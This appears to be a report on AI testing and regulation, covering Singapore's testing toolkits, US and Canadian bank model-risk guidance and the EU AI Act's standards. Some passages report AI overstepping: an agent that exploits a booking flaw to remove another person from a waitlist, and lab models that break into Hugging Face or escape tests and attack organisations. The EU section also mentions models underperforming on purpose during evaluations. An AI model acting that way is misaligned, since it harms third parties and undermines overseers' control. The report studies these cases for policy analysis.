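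IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the final version of the guide, warns that a judge model can favour longer answers, give different verdicts on different runs and make the same kinds of mistake as the application. In the pilot's report, Leigh Bates of PwC says a judge may also be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, though PwC had not seen this happen.

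Most testers checked their judges against human experts. Experts label a sample of replies, the tester compares their labels with the judge's, and someone rewrites the judge's prompt when the labels differ. The rate of agreement is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. If experts find 10 bad replies in a sample of 200, a judge that catches five of them and wrongly flags five good replies agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses half of the failures.

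The criteria can also be ambiguous. A reply that is "faithful to its source" may be one that the source fully supports, or just one that the source doesn't contradict. If a clinic's leaflet gives only the opening hours and the chatbot adds that parking is free, the reply fails on the first meaning and passes on the second. Two careful testers could therefore report different rates for the same chatbot, as happened with the lender's ambiguous replies.

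Even with a perfect judge, a small sample limits what a test can show. The testing firm Resaro used 400 samples for an assistant that summarises money-laundering alerts. A tester who finds no failures in 400 representative cases can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.75%. The Starter Kit repeats a claim from a guest article in the pilot's report that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 63%.

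### The Starter Kit and the proposed standard

The consultation draft of the Starter Kit covered four risks: hallucination (made-up or incorrect statements), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies and published version 1.0 in January 2026, adding a fifth risk, bias in decision-making.

The guide sets no universal pass mark because a hallucination matters less in a poetry app than in a medical chatbot. Each company sets its own threshold before testing. It can compare the application with human performance, an earlier version or competing products. For the most serious harms, such as content that facilitates terrorism, IMDA recommends tolerating no failures on the benchmark. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses across its 1,600 prompts.

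A company may also change its threshold after seeing the results, if it documents the evidence for doing so. This is sensible when the results show that the remaining failures are harmless or worse than expected. However, it also lets the company decide what counts as a pass, although it has the most to gain from passing.

Singapore wants to turn this work into an international standard. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, IMDA and EnterpriseSG (2026) put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit. It is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The project is still at an early stage, with only a working group's draft.

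The proposed standard covers only text-based systems, and AI has already developed beyond them. In October 2026 IMDA released another starter kit, this one for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports one of the incidents that prompted it. An agent asked to book a gym class exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have recorded a success. Testers using the new kit examine the agent's tools, the information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions.

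### Accrediting the testers

Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, after some pilot participants had asked for a way to recognise competent testing firms. On 14 October IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the pilot.

In accreditation, the foundation assesses the firm that tests an AI system instead of the system itself. It checks the firm's technical methods against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and reviews its track record, finances and capacity. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that firms are recognised for specific competencies, so accreditation doesn't mean that a firm can test every type of AI system.

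Accreditation lasts 12 months. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, that new kinds of risk and problems with connected systems are out of scope, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes. The company that buys the test is still responsible for any remaining risk.

The 12 months apply to the tester, not its findings, so a report can outlast the version it describes, as with New York's audit. The Starter Kit recommends repeating the tests after a significant change, such as a switch to a new model, but companies are not required to.

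The foundation charges no fees for accreditation, which removes one reason to be lenient, but it is still close to the firms it assesses. It aims to grow the market for testing and may introduce accredited firms to customers, and IMDA lists Resaro among the foundation's premier members. The arrangement may work well while the field is small, but an accreditor with no stake in the market would be more convincing.

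### Whether the process checks survived better than the tests

Singapore's eleven principles and its process checks survived the arrival of generative AI, but language models needed a new toolkit for technical tests. The process checks lasted partly because they leave the test methods to others. One of them recommends that companies "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms". This advice applies equally well to a credit scorer, a chatbot and a gym-booking agent, but a company can follow it only if somebody has worked out how to test that kind of system.

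Of the technical tests, the fairness calculations remained the most usable. IMDA's guide applies the old error rates to language models that make recommendations, provided the tester has a defined way to extract a decision such as "recommended" from the text. This is straightforward for a hiring tool that ends each summary with a verdict, but it would be hard to do for the lender's chatbot, because many of its replies contain no decision. The guide also includes a version of the matched CV test.

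The idea behind the robustness test carried over too, but testers needed new ways to alter the input, such as misspellings and adversarial prompts. Explainability has no direct successor among the guide's five risks. The closest thing is testing inside the application, as Softserve did at the hospital. This can show which step went wrong, but not why the model misread the report.

### What a voluntary test without a pass mark proves

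A company that uses these tools decides whether to test, which risks to include, what score is good enough and whether to publish the result. A good published result therefore shows that one version of an application met a target the company chose. Outsiders can't tell how many other companies got poor results and didn't publish them. In New York, employers covered by the law must at least publish their figures.

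The results can still be useful to people who see the details. Developers can fix the faults, and a hospital buying a summariser could require a report from an outside tester and a new test after every change of model. The hospital could also choose its own threshold, so the lack of a universal pass mark would hardly matter to it.

Comparing two products is harder, because one chatbot may score 97% on an easy set of prompts and another 93% on a hard one. Participants in the pilot wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result for the same system, but the pilot didn't measure how closely testers' results agree. Two firms did test the airport's chatbot, but one used adversarial prompts while the other simulated ordinary travellers. The foundation could measure agreement fairly cheaply by giving all five accredited firms the same chatbot and the same list of risks, then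 comparing their reports.

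## Model validation rules for American banks

American banks test their own models, and government examiners then review that testing. Many of the tests compare a model's predictions with what later happened. One document set out how banks should run these tests for fifteen years, until regulators replaced it in April 2026 with a version that does not cover generative AI.

### Model risk and the 2011 guidance

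Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. The model may contain an error, or the bank may use a sound model for the wrong job, such as applying a mortgage model to credit cards.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed this risk in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter. The third federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017.

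SR 11-7 defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The input can be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, but the output must be quantitative. According to a footnote, more qualitative approaches are outside the guidance, but banks should still subject them to a rigorous control process.

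The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need the right incentives, technical competence and enough influence that developers can't ignore them. Validators should generally have had no part in building or using the model. Banks should review every model, including those bought from vendors, at least once a year and validate any material change.

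### Validating a credit-default model

Suppose a bank estimates the probability p that a borrower will default within a year, using this formula:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debt ÷ annual income)

A borrower who owes half a year's income and has missed no payments has z = −3, so p is 4.7%. Two missed payments raise z to −1.4 and p to 19.8%.

Validation has three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, concerns the model's design and data. Missed payments raise the estimated risk, as they should. If the borrower's debt rises from 50% to 51% of income, p moves only from 4.74% to 4.83%, so the model is stable. The validators would also check whether the data used to set the weights includes a recession.

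Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with real events. In a back-test, the bank uses a period that played no part in building the model:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Range from chance (95%) | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 4 to 16 | 12 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 28 to 52 | 62 |
| High | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 81 to 119 | 104 |

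The model ranks the bands correctly but underestimates the risk in the medium one, so the bank should find out why and probably recalibrate the model. The ranges assume that borrowers default independently, but in a recession many default together, so the true ranges are wider. This back-test takes a year. In the meantime, the bank could count missed first payments as one of the "early warning" metrics that SR 11-7 recommends.

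Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as conditions change. The bank confirms, for instance, that applicants' incomes still arrive as annual rather than monthly figures, and compares the model's estimates with a benchmark such as a credit bureau's data. It also tracks overrides. If loan officers approve 100 people the model would have rejected, and those people repay as reliably as other borrowers, the officers are seeing something the model doesn't account for.

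### Validating a language model

The same bank now rents a language model from a vendor and uses it to answer customers' questions and draft credit memos, the documents in which a loan officer makes the case for lending to a business.

Conceptual soundness is very hard to assess. Validators have no short list of variables whose weights they can check for the expected sign. The vendor may not disclose the training data, and even with full access, validators would have no accepted theory of how billions of parameters produce an answer about overdraft fees. They can still review what the bank added, such as the instructions, the documents the model retrieves and the systems it can access.

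Outcomes analysis works for some answers. If the assistant tells a customer that the late fee is $30, a reviewer can check the fee schedule. If 10 of 500 sampled answers are wrong, 100,000 questions a month would produce about 2,000 wrong answers. But this is a spot check of facts, not a back-test, because the assistant makes no forecast.

The memos are harder to validate. Suppose a draft omits a pending lawsuit, the officer approves the loan and the business fails two years later. The default doesn't show whether the omission caused the loss, since the officer's judgment and the economy also affected the outcome. The bank could randomly assign officers to work with or without the model and compare how their loans turn out, but the vendor would probably have replaced the model before the results were in.

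Monitoring carries over best, since the bank can log complaints and repeat a fixed set of questions after every update. Some signals become ambiguous, though. If officers rewrite 40% of drafts in January and 10% in June, the drafts may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading them carefully. Benchmarking against a second language model has a similar weakness, because both models may have learned the same mistake.

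SR 11-7 has a procedure for models that a bank can't fully validate, for example because it lacks data. The bank documents the gap, tells users and senior management about it, and adds other controls. This procedure works for a language model without any change. If the model writes memos about borrowers, the bank could require officers to check every figure against the borrower's accounts.

### Stretching the guidance

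Machine learning fitted SR 11-7 fairly well. A neural network that predicts defaults still outputs a probability, so a bank can back-test it exactly as it would the formula above. Conceptual soundness was harder to assess, because the weights have no obvious meaning, and yearly reviews were poorly suited to models that developers retrain every month.

In March 2021 the three bank regulators and two other federal agencies asked financial institutions how they used and governed AI and what difficulties they had (regreport.info, *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention*, 2021). That August, in its handbook for examiners, the OCC addressed AI systems that don't meet the definition of a model. According to the website State of AI, it told banks to match their risk management to "the level of risk of the function that the AI supports". The OCC extended model risk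 management to these systems without changing the definition.

State of AI also describes SR 11-7 as the main framework that regulators were applying to generative AI by April 2026. Banks don't publish their validation reports, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly they applied it. Its wording certainly fit generative AI poorly. A language model that gives each complaint a fraud score produces a quantitative estimate, but one that drafts letters doesn't, unless the word probabilities it computes internally count. On a literal reading, the drafting tool belonged under the 2011 footnote on qualitative approaches. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of these multi-purpose systems. Four days after that article, the regulators removed such systems from the guidance.

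### What SR 26-2 changed

The three agencies issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It differs from its predecessor in several ways:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only "complex" ones, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
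| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in total assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Status | Banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Smaller banks with many complex models may still find the guidance relevant. The agencies have promised not to criticize banks for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For example, a bank that skips a validation may face action if its lending becomes unsafe as a result.

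Validation still has the same three parts. The agencies now accept that when a model's theory is hard to evaluate, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. They also confirm that the principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which makes the extension to machine learning official.

Footnote 3 ended the extension to generative AI by excluding generative and agentic models from the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk, including its advice on AI that falls outside the definition of a model (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

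The footnote gives no rule for systems that combine both kinds of model. Suppose a language model extracts applicants' incomes from their tax returns and passes them to the default model. Only the default model is in scope. If the language model misreads 3% of the incomes, the default model's back-test results may get worse without revealing the cause. A careful validator would test the extraction as part of checking the inputs, but another could skip it because the language model is out of scope.

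In the same bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned "in the near future" to ask for information on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described this request as a plan. The agencies don't appear to have published the request or any replies by early December 2026. They have been questioning banks privately, and The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites unnamed sources who said the regulators were "not yet being prescriptive".

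### Whether the exclusion was a good idea

A test that doesn't fit the model can be worse than no test. If examiners expected a back-test for the customer assistant, the validators could produce one by counting something convenient, such as the share of customers who didn't complain. The bank's directors would then see a validated model, even though many customers who got wrong answers would never have noticed the errors. Detailed rules might also be out of date within months. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk-management and governance practices to support banks' adoption of generative AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

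The obvious objection is that the least understood systems now have the least specific rules. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out the problems themselves. The timing is also awkward, because in its spring risk report the OCC expected that banks might use generative and agentic AI more for "material financial decisions" and acknowledged that methods for validating it were still evolving (summarised in Goodwin, 2026, *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon*). In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

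The argument about false confidence is a good reason not to demand a back-test of a chatbot, but a much weaker reason to drop everything else in SR 11-7. The guidance also asked for a list of models in use, independent reviewers, written limits on use and a procedure for incomplete validation, none of which depends on a numerical output. The agencies could have waived outcomes analysis for generative models and kept the other provisions.

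Still, the exclusion probably changed less than the new enforcement policy did. Examiners no longer criticise a bank for departing from SR 26-2, even on a default model that is clearly in scope. Other recent policies have made it harder for examiners to criticise banks on any subject. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap those policies because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

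### A separate framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for what the government used to call artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). According to a footnote, it is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 covers the rest.

Its main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of failure, whatever the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts, yet SR 26-2 would probably not count the rule-based agent as a model. In the hypothetical bank, an assistant that can refund fees would have tighter limits and need more human approval than one that only explains them.

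According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may adapt how often and how independently they validate a system that changes quickly, gives varying answers or depends on a vendor's updates. They may monitor rare but serious failures, such as a wrong instruction about a stolen card, as well as average performance.

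The framework amounts to a loose second track. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the framework sets no expectations for banks, which don't have to use it to assess themselves. State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September.

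### Supervisors who kept AI in scope

Canada took the opposite approach and widened its definition of a model. Its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a new *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The old version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to DWW's *New guidance for AI models financial sector take effect May 2027*. The new one defines a model as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data "to generate results". A drafted credit memo is a result, so the guideline covers the language model that drafts it.

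To keep the work manageable, each institution rates its models by risk, based on factors such as their financial importance, autonomy and effect on customers. The rating determines how often independent reviewers examine a model, who has to approve it and how closely the institution monitors it. The institution can skip most of the requirements for models with negligible risk.

During the consultation, banks asked how far this approach extended, and OSFI answered in the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*. Some respondents wanted a narrower definition, but OSFI had made it broad on purpose. Respondents also asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents, from the requirements for high-risk models, and OSFI left this to each bank's risk rating. When asked what it expected for generative models, OSFI replied that its principles "do not vary based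 on the algorithmic approach".

OSFI was stricter about vendors. It made no concession for those that refuse to share documentation, and it rejected a grace period for validating their updates after deployment. A bank may only adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited uses of a model before validation is complete. Banks could find this difficult with a rented language model if the vendor changes it without asking them.

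Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority made a smaller change to the wording. Its guidance dated May 2024 closely follows the American definition of 2011, but defines a model as turning data into "output" instead of quantitative estimates. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Unlike AI Verify, they set out a supervisor's expectations for financial institutions, which would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

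Keeping language models in scope doesn't make them easier to validate. A Canadian reviewer judging the conceptual soundness of a rented chatbot will know as little about its training data as an American one, and may approve it anyway because the process requires a decision. But if the chatbot's risk is more than negligible, the Canadian bank must at least list it, rate it and have someone independent review it. There will be no evidence on whether this catches more problems until after May 2027.

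## The European Union's AI Act and its technical standards

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission modelled it on EU law for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of the rules from the original design don't apply yet, largely because the technical standards that companies need are late.

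### From intended purpose to presumed conformity

The 2021 proposal assigned each AI system to a risk class based on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The proposal banned a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring. It classed others as high-risk, including safety components of regulated products and listed uses such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. It set few or no requirements for most other systems.

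The hypothetical lender's classifier judges creditworthiness, so it is high-risk under the Act. Its provider must manage risks, check the data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act specifies no error rates. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it chose in advance and that suit the system's purpose. An obvious metric for this classifier would be the false rejection rate in each group.

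Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail of the Act's requirements. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, which checks each finished standard against the Act. If the standard is adequate, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A system that meets a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks it breaks the law has to prove it. Companies may comply without following the standards, but they must then show that their systems meet the requirements.

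The credit scorer's provider can do the whole assessment without an outside certifier. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need one.

### Why general-purpose models did not fit

If a developer rents a language model to thousands of companies without specifying a purpose, there is no basis for assigning the model to a risk class. If the developer were instead held responsible for every purpose a customer might choose, it would have to test the model for hiring, policing, credit scoring and every other listed use, with different metrics for each.

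The Act as adopted puts much of the burden on the customer. If the lender uses a general-purpose chatbot to judge creditworthiness, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs information about the training and robustness of a model that another company built. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is usually called the Digital Omnibus, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the new provider needs. However, a company that clearly specifies that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one is exempt from a related duty to cooperate and hand over documentation.

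### How legislators added a second track

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, first tried to exclude general-purpose AI systems from the Act. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that putting such a system on the market should not by itself bring it under the Act.

By December 2022 the Council had switched to extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The requirements would apply once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. The Council would therefore have kept the idea of an intended purpose, but let developers define it by the uses they excluded.

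In June 2023, Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models". They would have to reduce foreseeable risks, test extensively, involve independent experts and register their models, regardless of how the models were used. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct.

The December 2023 compromise kept the separate track but reserved the heavier duties for the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the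 most advanced models at the time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

These developers must also evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, doesn't name any protocols.

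### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers could meet these duties. It then published guidelines on which models the duties cover, described in DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The developer defines in advance how much risk it will accept, then evaluates the model. It can use question sets, red teaming, simulations or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's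 help.

The Code specifies the quality of this work in more detail than its content. Evaluations should be valid and reproducible. Testers should try hard to elicit the model's full capabilities, since a poor prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless, and they should allow for a model underperforming on purpose. The developer should use independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search. For its most capable models, the developer should send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. There are exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

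The Code sets no benchmark or score, so it doesn't become obsolete when models saturate a particular test. The drawback is that developers choose their own tests and thresholds, as companies do under Singapore's Starter Kit, though developers in Europe must justify their choices to a regulator that can fine them.

The Code and the standards differ in most other respects too:

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
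|---|---|---|
| Object | High-risk systems and the companies that provide them | General-purpose models and their developers |
| What brings a product in | Its intended purpose | Its capability, usually inferred from training compute |
| Authors | A committee of experts whom national standards bodies appoint | Independent experts, with comments from about 1,000 participants |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites them | Signatories can rely on it to show compliance, but it gives no presumption |
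| First published | July 2026 | July 2025 |

Developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard for their models is published, under a provision reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Developers that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

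Legislators needed a way to identify the most capable models before anyone had tested them, so they set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

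A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Using 17 trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^25 and give the developer new legal duties, although the extra text would hardly change what the model can do.

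Still, compute has some practical advantages. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on which benchmark an assessor prefers. The line also spared small companies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros, and says that only a handful of companies were developing such models. (The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text.)

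The training-compute threshold becomes a less accurate guide to ability over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 operations would fall far below the threshold but be as capable as one that had only just crossed it two years earlier. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training compute. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies cross the threshold with models well behind the best.

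These changes call for opposite corrections to the compute threshold, so a single number can't account for both for long. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. But if the concern is a fixed danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as it takes less compute to train a model with that ability.

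The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make a change necessary. Its amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, its training data and its compute. This power is useful for covering models that the threshold misses, but only if the Commission or the panel notices them.

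### What Anthropic's compute figures imply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some unusually relevant figures in December 2026. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, training took less than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. (Kaplan was mainly discussing perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for limits on development.)

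This doesn't show that any leading model falls below the European threshold, which is 10^25 operations, a tenth of 10^26. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fit Kaplan's description and still be at five times the threshold. Kaplan adds that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, which could put some of them near or below the European threshold.

The figures are a bigger problem for a threshold of 10^26. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses that number to define a frontier model, so most of the year's Claude models would fall outside it. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures are also a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since less compute is easier to hide. A reply on the same page notes that "most" does not mean all, so Anthropic's largest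 models may have used more.

Kaplan's statement also implies that compute is a poor way to rank models. If algorithms account for most of the progress, two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability, especially if they were trained a year apart. Regulators can still use a compute threshold to decide which developers to ask for evaluations, because training a leading model remains expensive and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But they shouldn't assume a model is less capable because it falls just under the threshold.

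### Late standards and a fast track

The standards for high-risk systems come from JTC 21, a joint committee that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and wanted them by April 2025. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

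The committee missed the deadline by a wide margin. Drafts normally go out for public consultation, called an enquiry, before a final vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the enquiry on the logging standard was due in February 2025 but began in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity standard was delayed by more than eight months.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, the two bodies would skip the formal vote and publish it, leaving any comments from the enquiry for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

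Skipping the vote saves months, but the standard could then be published with a faulty robustness test, even if someone had pointed out during the enquiry that the test doesn't work for a certain kind of system. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies would get a presumption of conformity from the faulty test, at least until the next version appeared.

The table combines the July 2026 status list in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with later events and the publication dates forecast for two of the drafts:

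| Standard | Position in July 2026 | Published or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Approved in a formal vote | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | In public consultation | January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | In public consultation | May 2027 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | In public consultation | No date given |
| Bias (prEN 18283) and data quality (prEN 18284) | Consultation expected in September | No date given |

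The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It appears to have been the only AI Act standard both on sale and cited in the Official Journal by early December.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything", but it is a process check, like certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's. ISO/IEC 42119-8, the draft on testing text generators that Singapore supports, might have the same problem. The lender's supplier can now find out how to run a compliant quality system, but not how to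 show that a credit scorer is accurate enough.

### The Omnibus delay

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Union gives late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

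The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on when standards and other guidance were ready, with the two dates as the latest possible start. Legislators made the dates fixed. This gives companies certainty and removes an incentive to delay the law, since companies' own employees help write the standards and could have worked slowly.

The new schedule is tight. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after the standard was adopted. If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027 and the Commission takes three months again, companies will have about three months to use the cited version before the duties begin. The bias and data standards are further behind. If they take a year from the start of consultation to publication, as the logging standard is expected to, the Commission would cite them around the deadline.

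If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties don't apply to it until its design changes significantly. Putting a single unit on the market before then is enough to exempt the whole model. A credit scorer that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years. If it is meant for use by public authorities, however, its provider must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to describe an updated system as the same system, and New York's hiring law gives employers a similar reason.

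### The first investigations of general-purpose models

The Omnibus didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of annual revenue.

The first cases concern accidents during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were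 assessing the companies' replies.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they were doing exempt research and never planned a real-world test. The Commission can reply that developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use.

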